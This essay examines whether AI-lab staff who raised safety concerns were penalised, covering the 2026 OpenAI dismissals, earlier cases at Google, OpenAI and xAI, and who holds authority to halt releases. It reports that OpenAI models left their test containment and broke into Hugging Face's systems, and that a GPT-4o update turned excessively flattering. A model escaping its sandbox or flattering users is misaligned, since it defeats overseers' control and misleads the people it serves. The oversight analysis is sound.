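But OpenAI can reasonably reply that METR's team had come to study how the company's agents behaved in July, and that permission to do that wouldn't necessarily extend to the design of an unreleased model. When an employee discusses work in a private app that deletes messages, the employer also can't check what he said. Using the app may itself have broken the rules, depending on what they were. The deletion hurts the researchers too, since any messages that would have cleared them may be gone.

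OpenAI also had reasons to worry about secrecy that had nothing to do with these three. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals came weeks after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. A company in that position might well overreact to a suspected leak, even if it had no objection to the suspects' concern for safety.

### The letter from House Democrats

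On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the firings. Casar was already pressing OpenAI about its security. On 2 September, his office announced that he had found the company's answers to an earlier letter about the Hugging Face incident insufficient (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026).

The new letter contained 11 sets of questions, with a deadline of 13 November. Constantin reports that the lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a firing offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

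The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", which doesn't fit the researchers' own account very well. A whistleblower typically admits to disclosing something and argues that it was justified. These researchers say, according to Constantin, that they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company, and they describe their outside contacts as part of their jobs. The promise the lawmakers asked for might have protected Korbak and Balesni if OpenAI's suspicions were correct, but it would not have protected Wang if OpenAI fired her over the email.

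OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer, though it may have replied privately. The letter came from individual members of Congress and wasn't a subpoena, so the company was free to ignore it. A lawsuit would be harder to ignore, but it is unclear whether any of the three has sued or intends to.

### Did safety work cause the dismissals?

The dismissals easily meet two parts of the test for a career penalty. All three people lost their jobs, and OpenAI knew about their safety work because it had hired them to do it. It is harder to show that they were dismissed because of that work, and the answer may differ among the three.

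The question of how the security team decided whom to investigate affects them all. According to Free Press Journal's summary of the Journal's report, the three had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of AI systems visible and open to outside scrutiny. If the team questioned everyone who knew about Astra's design, that campaigning probably had little to do with the result.

But if the team went first to the people who had complained about unmonitorable designs, their views would have helped get them fired even if the search found a real breach, because a quieter colleague who had committed the same breach would never have had to unlock a phone. OpenAI could fairly answer that people who object to a design are natural suspects when someone leaks it. A list of the employees the team questioned, with dates and the reason for choosing each one, would do much to settle whether their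 views played a part.

Korbak has the best claim that OpenAI fired him over safety work, if his account of the meeting is accurate. Briefing METR was safety work, and he says OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the reason for firing him. But "the way I communicated" could refer to what he said or how he said it. OpenAI may have objected to what he told the investigators, for instance because he was frank about failures the company wanted to keep quiet, and that would be a career penalty for safety work. Or it may have objected to his methods, such as sending sensitive files through a private app. In that case, whether he was penalized for safety work depends on how OpenAI would have treated an engineer who sent equally sensitive files to a chip supplier in the same way.

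It also matters whether there was a rule to break. OpenAI says its policies are clear, while Korbak and his colleagues say the company was still working them out during the investigation. Dated copies of the policies, together with the agreement that set out what METR could see, should show who is right. Korbak's messages to METR would show whether he went beyond what either allowed, and METR presumably has copies of at least some of those messages.

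Korbak would be in a fairly strong position if a law with the contributing-factor standard covers him, because OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him anyway. His case is much less certain under the but-for standard, because nobody outside the company knows what else its investigators found.

Balesni's work may have conflicted with OpenAI's commercial interests. He wanted AI companies to accept limits on designs that are hard to monitor, and OpenAI's newest model reportedly owed some of its performance to such a design. That gives the company a possible motive for firing him, but it doesn't prove that this was the reason. He says senior people supported the project, which makes it less likely that they fired him for it, unless they stopped supporting it after the leak.

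Balesni agrees that he shared materials with outsiders but says he removed the sensitive parts first, so his dispute with OpenAI may be over whether he removed enough. Someone could check this by comparing what he sent with the originals, and his emails to managers and board members should show how much they had approved. If they knew roughly what he was sending and let him carry on, it would be hard to justify firing him for it without a warning.

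The reason **Wang** reports for her dismissal has nothing to do with safety. OpenAI's first statement mentioned "accessing" sensitive information, which may well refer to the executive's email. By her account, she made one honest mistake, caused largely by the IT department's failure, and reported it almost at once. Most employers wouldn't fire someone for that, so either OpenAI knows something she has left out, the company was unusually harsh, or the email wasn't the real reason.

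Even if the email was a pretext, the real reason may not have been safety. OpenAI might, for example, have suspected her of the press leak but been unable to prove it. Nothing public connects her dismissal with a particular warning or objection, so the evidence for a career penalty is currently weaker in her case than in Korbak's. Her case may also be the easiest of the three to resolve, because her requests to IT, the log of which messages she opened and her note to the executive would probably confirm or refute her story. If they confirmed it, the best comparison would be a recruiter who had the same access and made the same mistake.

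None of the three is publicly known to have lost their job for asking to delay a particular launch. Their second recommendation comes closest to such a request, but it concerns a whole class of designs, and they wrote it after OpenAI fired them. A few days before the firings, OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. There is no public sign that any of the three prompted that decision, or that the colleagues who did were penalized for it.

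The case therefore bears on launch delays only indirectly, mainly through outside evaluators. An evaluator can find a fault that holds up a release, but often only if someone at the company explains how the systems work and where to look. If OpenAI fired Korbak for being too open with METR, the next person in his job has a reason to tell evaluators less, and the evaluators may miss such faults.

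## Other cases since 2020

Similar disputes have occurred at OpenAI, Google and xAI since at least December 2020. Few of the people involved were trying to delay a particular launch. The closest to doing so were Ryan Beiermeister, who opposed a new ChatGPT feature, and Devin Kim, who wanted stronger safeguards on xAI's chatbot.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the social harms of AI. In late 2020 Gebru co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions, including being told who had reviewed the paper, and said she would agree on a leaving date if Google couldn't meet them. Google said it couldn't, and that it was accepting her resignation immediately.

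Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her. Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research and that she had submitted it for review a day before it was due, although reviewers needed two weeks. Google also objected to an email in which she told colleagues to stop working on its diversity programmes.

Google's claim that she resigned is hard to accept, because she had offered to discuss a leaving date, not to leave the same day. Google's reason for wanting her gone is less clear. Without the paper there would have been no ultimatum, so her research on risk probably led to her losing her job. But Google might have reacted the same way to an ultimatum about anything else. Her team said Google often approved papers at short notice, which suggests it applied the two-week rule to her unusually strictly.

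Google fired Mitchell two months later, in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. It had locked her work account in January, after she reportedly used a script to search it for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about discrimination and about Gebru's dismissal. Both accounts could be true, and there is no public evidence on whether Google would have fired an engineer who copied similar files for some other reason.

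### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises the account Aschenbrenner gave on a podcast that June.

By that account, he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI was doing too little to protect its model weights and research secrets from spies, particularly Chinese ones. He sent it to the board after a major security incident. Human resources told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive, and gave him an official warning. Later a team went through his communications and found a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He says he had removed the confidential parts. The line OpenAI complained about mentioned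 planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) in 2027 or 2028, which he says was not secret.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that the company disputed his description of its security.

Aschenbrenner says that when OpenAI dismissed him, someone told him the security memo was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning". If someone at OpenAI did say that, he suffered a career penalty for the memo even if the leak was real, because he would have kept his job without the memo. OpenAI could answer that employers normally treat a second offence more severely. But his first offence was sending the memo to the board, which oversees the company, and that is hard to see as misconduct.

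Only Aschenbrenner has described that conversation. He also mentions another possible motive for firing him. In November 2023, after the board fired Sam Altman, the great majority of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign. Aschenbrenner didn't sign, and he says the company later questioned him about the Superalignment team's loyalty. OpenAI may have fired him partly because it doubted his loyalty, which would be bad for the company's culture but would differ from punishing him for a warning about security.

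### Ryan Beiermeister and ChatGPT's "adult mode"

OpenAI fired Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, in early January 2026, after she opposed a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal's original report. OpenAI told the Journal that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* reports that the dismissal followed a leave of absence.

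Her objection was widely shared. OpenAI's own advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the feature, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, and the company's age checks mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With 100 million under-age users a week, that error rate could have let in up to 12 million minors. OpenAI delayed the plan twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, as The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes.

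This supports Beiermeister's judgement about the product but does very little to explain why she lost her job, since an executive can be right about a launch and still have mistreated a colleague. Other employees also opposed the feature, and there are no reports that OpenAI fired them for it. That counts slightly in the company's favour, although a vice-president's opposition is a bigger obstacle than a junior engineer's. Her case remains unproven, and it would help to know when the colleague complained and whether he or anyone who handled the complaint was working on the launch.

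### Devin Kim at xAI

Kim's case is unusual because it is in court. In June 2026 he sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and its owner SpaceX in California. His lawyers' complaint, *Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, 2026), gives a detailed account, but no court has yet tested its allegations. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, according to *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026).

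Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and was promoted within the year. From December 2024 he complained that the company was putting too little into safety. He worried that its chatbot, Grok, could help people make bombs or biological weapons. His manager, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly answered that "AI safety is useless" and resisted adding safeguards before the release of Grok 4 in July 2025. That month Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and Kim moved to the safety team full-time.

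He then studied whether Grok treated racial groups differently, concluded that it did, and sent a report to the legal department. On Friday 12 September he briefed Musk, who told him that Ba had been unable to name a single rubric xAI used to evaluate its models. The following Monday, in the week Kim planned to present his work to the company's leaders, Ba told him the project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim phoned Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, who joined the meeting and objected. Hendrycks later told Kim that Ba had kept changing his reasons. Kim also alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting, which would have made the shares his.

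If these facts are right, Kim has a strong case. He had been complaining for nine months without losing his job, and Ba acted only after the findings reached Musk. Ba may have been angrier about the embarrassment than the safety work, but that wouldn't help xAI much under the but-for test, since Kim's safety briefing caused the embarrassment.

There are reasons for caution, though. According to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, Musk wanted proper safety testing and Ba was defying him, yet when Kim wrote to Musk that night asking for his job back, Musk didn't reply. Kim's most important witness, Hendrycks, is also not entirely independent, because he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that made Kim its president a few days before Kim sued. Ba's messages from that weekend would be better evidence than either man's memory, and the lawsuit may force xAI to produce them.

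### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. OpenAI then asked him to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which would have barred him from criticising the company. In a statement reproduced by thezvi, he says the documents and his exchanges with OpenAI made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the equity, and he didn't sign.

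OpenAI was threatening to take back vested equity, which is pay that employees have already earned. That is harsher than offering departing employees extra money for their silence, which is an ordinary, if unattractive, bargain. Aschenbrenner faced a milder version of the same choice, because OpenAI fired him shortly before his first shares vested. He says the company offered him the equity, worth nearly $1 million, if he signed the exit documents, but he too refused.

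After Vox reported on the terms in May 2024, OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled and would not cancel anyone's vested equity. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that the company also said it was removing some of the language. thezvi objected that OpenAI had only said it didn't intend to enforce existing clauses, which is weaker than cancelling them. Kokotajlo welcomed the change but found it worrying that leaders who had approved the policy said they didn't know about it.

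The cause is much clearer here than in the dismissals, because OpenAI put the threat in writing. But the threat applied to departing staff in general and to criticism of any kind, so it wasn't a response to Kokotajlo's views on safety. OpenAI could have used it to penalize anyone who left and later gave a public warning. Kokotajlo apparently lost nothing in the end, though he couldn't have known that when he refused to sign. Former employees who did sign may have kept quiet for years, and nobody outside the company knows how many had something to say about safety.

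### Lost computing power and lost position

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under Jan Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Aschenbrenner says the team relied heavily on this promise to recruit people, and that OpenAI broke it.

Leike resigned in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever. He wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. OpenAI closed the team and moved its members to other groups. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

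OpenAI could argue that it hadn't broken a four-year promise in the first ten months, because it might have planned to provide most of the computing power later, but closing the team made that argument much weaker. Even a broken promise isn't necessarily a career penalty. If every research team lost computing power to ChatGPT, then Superalignment was a low priority and its members weren't singled out. Aschenbrenner dates the change to the months after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman. If he is right that the vote and the change were connected, OpenAI may have penalized the researchers for their leader's vote. The company's records of how it divided computing power between teams before and after that month would help show which explanation is right.

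Platformer describes a familiar sequence at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards and gives their work priority for a while. Executives then lose interest and money gets tighter. Some staff protest publicly, and the company breaks up the team and says its work is now everyone's responsibility.

Google's more recent reorganisation fits this only partly, since the team still exists. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that Google was moving about 90 people who worked on responsible AI out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared becoming less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they worried about losing access.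 Google disputes that the move will harm their work. Less access to unreleased models would be a serious loss, but there is no public evidence that Google moved the team because of an objection, so it is too early to call the move a penalty.

### People who left in protest

Several DeepMind employees have left over safety or ethics with no reported penalty. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, objected to a deal that lets the US military use Google's AI. He said it lacked safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and that he had spent months urging stricter terms (Kanchwala, 2026, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*). He resigned after Google overruled him and the roughly 600 employees who reportedly opposed the deal. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, also resigned over military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).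 Two more researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, left in September over the pace of AI development. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) includes their warnings.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, also in September 2026, attracted far more attention. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 150 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's head of alignment publicly agreed with him that people building AI really believe it could kill everyone. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Coxon was due to testify on 5 October at a New York City Council hearing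 that Anthropic was also attending.

Coxon did lose money. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that employees had to stay for six before their equity vested. But he chose when to leave, and he still has equity in OpenAI. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners.

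Anthropic's mild response is only weak evidence that employees can object there without being punished. Coxon had already resigned, so the company could no longer fire him or take him off a project, and attacking him would have drawn more attention to his post. He also criticized the industry in general and, as far as anyone has reported, gave away no secrets. Anthropic's treatment of a current employee who says one of its own models isn't ready would be better evidence.

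### Why employers so often cite information handling

Eight people in these disputes lost their jobs, including the three OpenAI fired in October 2026. In five cases (Mitchell's, Aschenbrenner's and those three), the employer cited how the person had handled information.

One explanation is that a confidentiality breach makes a convenient pretext for firing someone. Confidentiality rules at AI companies are broad, and most people who work with outsiders have probably broken one. Suppose a third of a lab's staff have sent someone a document they shouldn't have. If the security team reads only the messages of the 12 people who complained about safety, it will find grounds to fire about four of them. All four will have broken the rule, but hundreds of colleagues who did the same will keep their jobs. Similarly, thezvi argues that if a shared planning document was the worst thing OpenAI found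 after going through all of Aschenbrenner's communications, he was probably more careful than most.

The other explanation is that safety work carries a real risk of mishandling secrets. Safety staff see unreleased models and detailed accounts of how to misuse them. They need to talk to outside testers and academics, and they may believe the public has a right to know about a danger. An employee with access to secrets and a motive to share them is more likely to do so than one who just wants the product to ship. The companies also have good reasons for secrecy, as Aschenbrenner argued in his own memo about spies.

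Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, made a version of this argument in 2024. He said that lab leaders had long let staff worry about AI risk in public, and that the "one red line" was sharing confidential information. He argued that letting safety staff disclose secrets whenever they thought it right would be dangerous and would destroy leaders' trust in them. The treatment of Coxon and of the hundreds of OpenAI employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition fits this description fairly well. Aschenbrenner's account doesn't, if he is right that he shared nothing confidential. thezvi also doubts that there is only one red line.

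Both explanations probably apply to some cases. A lab could help tell them apart by publishing, without names, how many people it disciplined and how many it fired for mishandling information each year, and how many of those worked on safety. If it fired engineers and salespeople for similar breaches at a similar rate, the pretext explanation would look much weaker.

### What the cases can and can't prove

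People at AI companies have lost jobs after raising concerns, but these cases can't show how common this is, because nobody has counted the people who objected and kept their jobs. Eight dismissals would be a rate of 40% if 20 people at these companies have raised a serious objection since 2020, but 0.4% if 2,000 have. Either rate would be lower if some of the dismissals weren't really about safety.

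The missing cases could change the picture in either direction. A researcher whose manager listened, delayed the launch and promoted her has no reason to call a journalist. The researchers whose concerns led OpenAI to drop GPT-6.1 Astra may be in that position, but the public doesn't know their names or how their careers are going. But a researcher who slowly lost computing power and left for a quieter job may never have told anyone why. Others may have settled with their employer, and settlements usually include a promise not to discuss them. Kim's lawsuit could also end in a settlement, which would probably keep most of xAI's evidence private.

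The famous cases are also likely to be the ambiguous ones, because disputes mostly reach the public when each side thinks it can win the argument. A company that has plainly fired someone for a safety warning has a strong reason to settle before the story gets out, and a researcher who plainly sold secrets will find few journalists willing to take up their cause.

The cases are also geographically biased. All these companies are American-owned, and many of their staff live in California, where they can sue, post on X and find reporters who specialize in the industry. A similar dispute at a Chinese lab would be much less likely to reach the English-language press, so the lack of a famous Chinese case is almost no evidence of how those labs treat people who object. The same caution applies to Meta, whose best-known whistleblower, Frances Haugen, disclosed documents about social media rather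 than the release of an AI model.

### How much the job market helps

Losing a job matters less if a researcher can quickly find a better one. Leike joined Anthropic within a month of leaving OpenAI. Mitchell went to Hugging Face, Gebru founded her own research institute and Aschenbrenner started an investment fund. Companies compete intensely for AI researchers in general. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) compares the market, including its salaries, to a professional sports draft.

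This is good evidence against the idea that one objection ends a career. It may also restrain employers, since a lab that drives out a respected researcher could lose that person to a rival. But a new job doesn't make up for every loss. Kim became president of a nonprofit about nine months after xAI fired him, a prominent position, but one that doesn't restore the xAI equity he says he lost. Researchers who move to another lab also lose access to the old lab's unreleased models. And the people whose next jobs are easy to trace tend to be well known.

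A rival may be happy to hire a researcher who resigned on principle, but more nervous about one whose last employer accused them of leaking. thezvi notes a similar worry that nobody may be willing to hire safety staff who say they would disclose secrets in an emergency.

Junior staff have much less protection. Someone two years out of university may have no well-known papers, and most of their work may be confidential, so they depend heavily on a reference from the manager they annoyed. They are also less likely to have savings or vested equity to live on while they look for another job.

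Visa holders also have a deadline. In the US, a worker on an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled foreign staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. An excellent researcher could probably find a sponsor in that time in the current market. But interviews at a large company can take several weeks, and anyone with a family or a pending application for permanent residence has a lot to lose by taking the risk.

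People outside research may be in the weakest position. The bidding war is for those who can build better models, and there is less reason to think it extends to policy staff, programme managers or contractors who check a model's answers. Some of them are well placed to notice that a launch isn't ready. Beiermeister, for example, worked on product policy. Her objection to "adult mode" concerned what ChatGPT should be allowed to do, and judging that doesn't require a machine-learning researcher.

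## Who can stop a release, and what happens when safety staff are overruled

Most of the people in these disputes could argue against a decision but not block it. Labs generally let their safety staff advise the people in charge that a model isn't ready. Some staff can also escalate an objection above the manager who rejected it, perhaps as far as the board. Far fewer have stop authority, the power to halt a test, a training run or a release until they are satisfied or someone more senior overrides them.

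The difference between advising, escalating and having stop authority matters most when time is short. Suppose an evaluator finds a serious fault on Monday and the launch is on Thursday. If she can only advise, she sends a memo, and if nobody answers it, the model comes out on Thursday. If she can escalate, the model still comes out on Thursday unless a director reads her memo and acts within three days. If she has stop authority, the people who want to launch have to find someone to overrule her.

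### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI describes its procedure in an appendix to its Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, reviews the test results for each release the framework covers. It can recommend the launch, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and propose other conditions. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk.

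Leadership can also decide without the group. According to the appendix, the group has no power to "filibuster", so its members can't hold up a launch by refusing to finish a review. Leadership appoints the members and the chair, and decides whether to renew members' one-year terms. A member who keeps recommending delays could therefore lose their seat within a year, and nobody would have to explain why. There is no public report of this happening, but it would penalise caution without drawing much attention.

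The board's Safety and Security Committee is above them. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and European law, places the committee under the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Altman, who decides on releases, left the committee in 2024 and so no longer helps to review his own decisions. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

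When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its Safety and Security Committee could require extra safeguards or halt a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, declined to tell the Associated Press soon afterwards whether it had ever halted one.

But the committee's members are directors, not staff, and can only act on problems they hear about. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the Preparedness Framework, and can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. These rights are useful, but the framework doesn't require the company to delay a release while someone investigates the complaint.

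Some staff have something closer to the authority to stop training. The teams who receive the most serious alerts from OpenAI's new monitoring system should pause the model's activity unless they can quickly rule out a real problem. This authority covers alarms from an automated detector, not a researcher's own judgement that a model needs another month.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's policy requires both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve a release. If it works as written, the officer can stop a launch by withholding approval, which OpenAI's advisory group cannot do. The 2024 version also required the two to share certain decisions, before acting on them, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who can elect directors. Sharing a decision is weaker than asking for approval, but it gives the board and the trust a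 chance to object.

In October 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is probably much better placed to say no to Amodei than an ordinary safety manager would be, but Kaplan has a large stake in the company and in the success of its research. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the officer and Amodei have ever disagreed about a release.

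Google DeepMind relies on committees to approve its response when a model reaches a warning threshold. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the response plan goes to bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The power to approve plans gives these bodies more authority than an advisory role would. But senior executives lead at least some of them, and the framework doesn't specify which body makes the final decision, so a researcher who wants to delay a model may not know whom to persuade.

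### Who manages the safety staff

Whether safety staff object to a release depends on their manager as well as their formal powers, because the person who sets their pay and assignments can make objecting easy or miserable. Labs rarely publish who manages their evaluators, so outsiders mostly learn about reporting lines when they change.

An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. Evaluators could hear about problems sooner if this places them alongside the people building the models, but they could also end up reporting to a manager who wants the model released.

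Security is similar. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting, relays employees' claims that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman isn't deeply involved. More recently, Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, took charge of securing the company's internal systems, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne. In August he reportedly moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security work. Few security chiefs could have reassigned that many engineers, but a product executive can also move them back when a launch is running late.

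Google moved its responsible-AI staff into the division that handles lobbying. Their new managers may care less about launch dates, but are also further from the people who set those dates.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

The clearest recent evidence of overruling concerns two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives some months before July 2026 to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The tests were meant to measure how advanced the models were and to help secure them. Executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say the company added no security measures in response.

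The New York Times, which saw the messages, published the story on 29 September. Business Standard carries part of it as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). A machine-written summary under the same title in The Straits Times (2026) mentions OpenAI's reply that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models left the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had run the test without some of the safeguards it uses for released products because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

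It isn't clear whether the two employees predicted the break-in. OpenAI admitted in August that its monitoring had concentrated on internal use and the main training runs, and hadn't covered every test or training run in which a model used tools, which is close to what they complained about. But the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the employees may have been worried about different models. Their emails aren't public, and it isn't clear whether the measures they wanted would have prevented the break-in.

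Better monitoring would at least have improved the company's chance of noticing in time. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team did see warning signs in late May. Their significance wasn't apparent to the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July. Authority to stop a release would help with failures like the one with the emails, where executives heard the warning and went ahead. Here the people in charge apparently never understood that there was a warning, so this failure needs better communication.

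There is no public evidence that the two employees suffered a career penalty. OpenAI overruled them, and as far as anyone has reported, they kept their jobs. The Times article came out two days before the news that OpenAI had fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang, but nothing published connects the two events.

### Years of complaints about security

Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had complained about security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Staff took their concerns to top leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. One complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work.

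OpenAI disputes part of this. According to AsiaOne, the company said that much of its most sensitive work is in separate, tightly restricted code repositories, and that the shared repository doesn't contain its model weights. A spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, said that OpenAI is one of the world's most targeted organisations, that it invests heavily in security, and that its recent actions were proof that the security programme was working.

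The five people are anonymous, and they spoke just after the arrest of the engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, when hindsight could easily have shaped their memories. Still, their account fits Aschenbrenner's story of his memo to the board. It also suggests that the power to escalate isn't worth much by itself, since these employees apparently reached the board, which could have ordered changes, and still felt that little had happened.

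Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. If he is right, executives may have believed the warnings but decided that acting on them would slow the company down too much. In that case, an employee couldn't change the decision by producing better evidence.

Some of these security requests conflict with what other safety staff want. Restricting access to research makes it harder for a spy to learn OpenAI's secrets, but also for an evaluator to check a colleague's work or explain it to METR. A lab can therefore listen to every group and still make one group's job harder by following another's advice.

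### A week to test GPT-4o, and less for o3

Complaints about rushed testing go back at least to GPT-4o, the model that OpenAI released in May 2024. An OpenAI representative told the Washington Post that the company had "squeezed" the safety testing into a week. The Post later reported, in an article reprinted by the Press Herald, that leaders had gone ahead despite employees' concerns about the timetable. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It also told a group of senators that it had consulted more than 100 outside experts about the model's risks.

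In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with o3, OpenAI's upcoming reasoning model. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023. OpenAI said it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests.

These durations aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4 was a new generation of model and OpenAI's testing methods were new, whereas by 2025 its staff could run many standard tests overnight and start testing early versions of a model. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Automation helps less with finding unexpected abilities like these, because someone has to think of the test first.

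The GPT-4o release is a better example of overruling than the o3 release, since employees reportedly objected to the GPT-4o schedule and leaders kept to it. For o3, the evidence is mainly that testers had little time, and it is less clear that anyone formally asked for more. OpenAI also released an update in 2025 that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although some of its testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

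### When labs do stop

OpenAI did slow down in 2026. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. The two-week halt to reinforcement learning followed. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

A second round of pauses concerned Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after a few days of evaluations the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it couldn't rule out that Astra had a Critical level of hacking ability. The next day it announced a pause on internal Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter controls. This may have been the first time a leading lab had publicly held back a model over fears about hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model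 delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

OpenAI staff had been asking for better monitoring for months, but the company greatly expanded it only after its models had broken into another company. OpenAI says its new safety measures weren't simply a reaction to the break-in, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. That is hard to accept for the first pauses, which began immediately afterward. A source told Axios that the incident had started a broader change in how AI labs think about safety.

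Astra is a better example of staff stopping something. After OpenAI's evaluators produced a result, the company paused some of the work within about a day. Unlike the two employees who sent emails, the evaluators had the Preparedness Framework behind them, which already specified a consequence for the result. Executives could have disputed the finding, but they couldn't easily have ignored it.

Even so, leaders kept a lot of discretion. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only some of the work, continued on a smaller scale, and was still rewriting the framework in mid-August. It could fairly argue that its new controls were the required safeguards, but the leaders who wanted the model also decided whether those controls were good enough.

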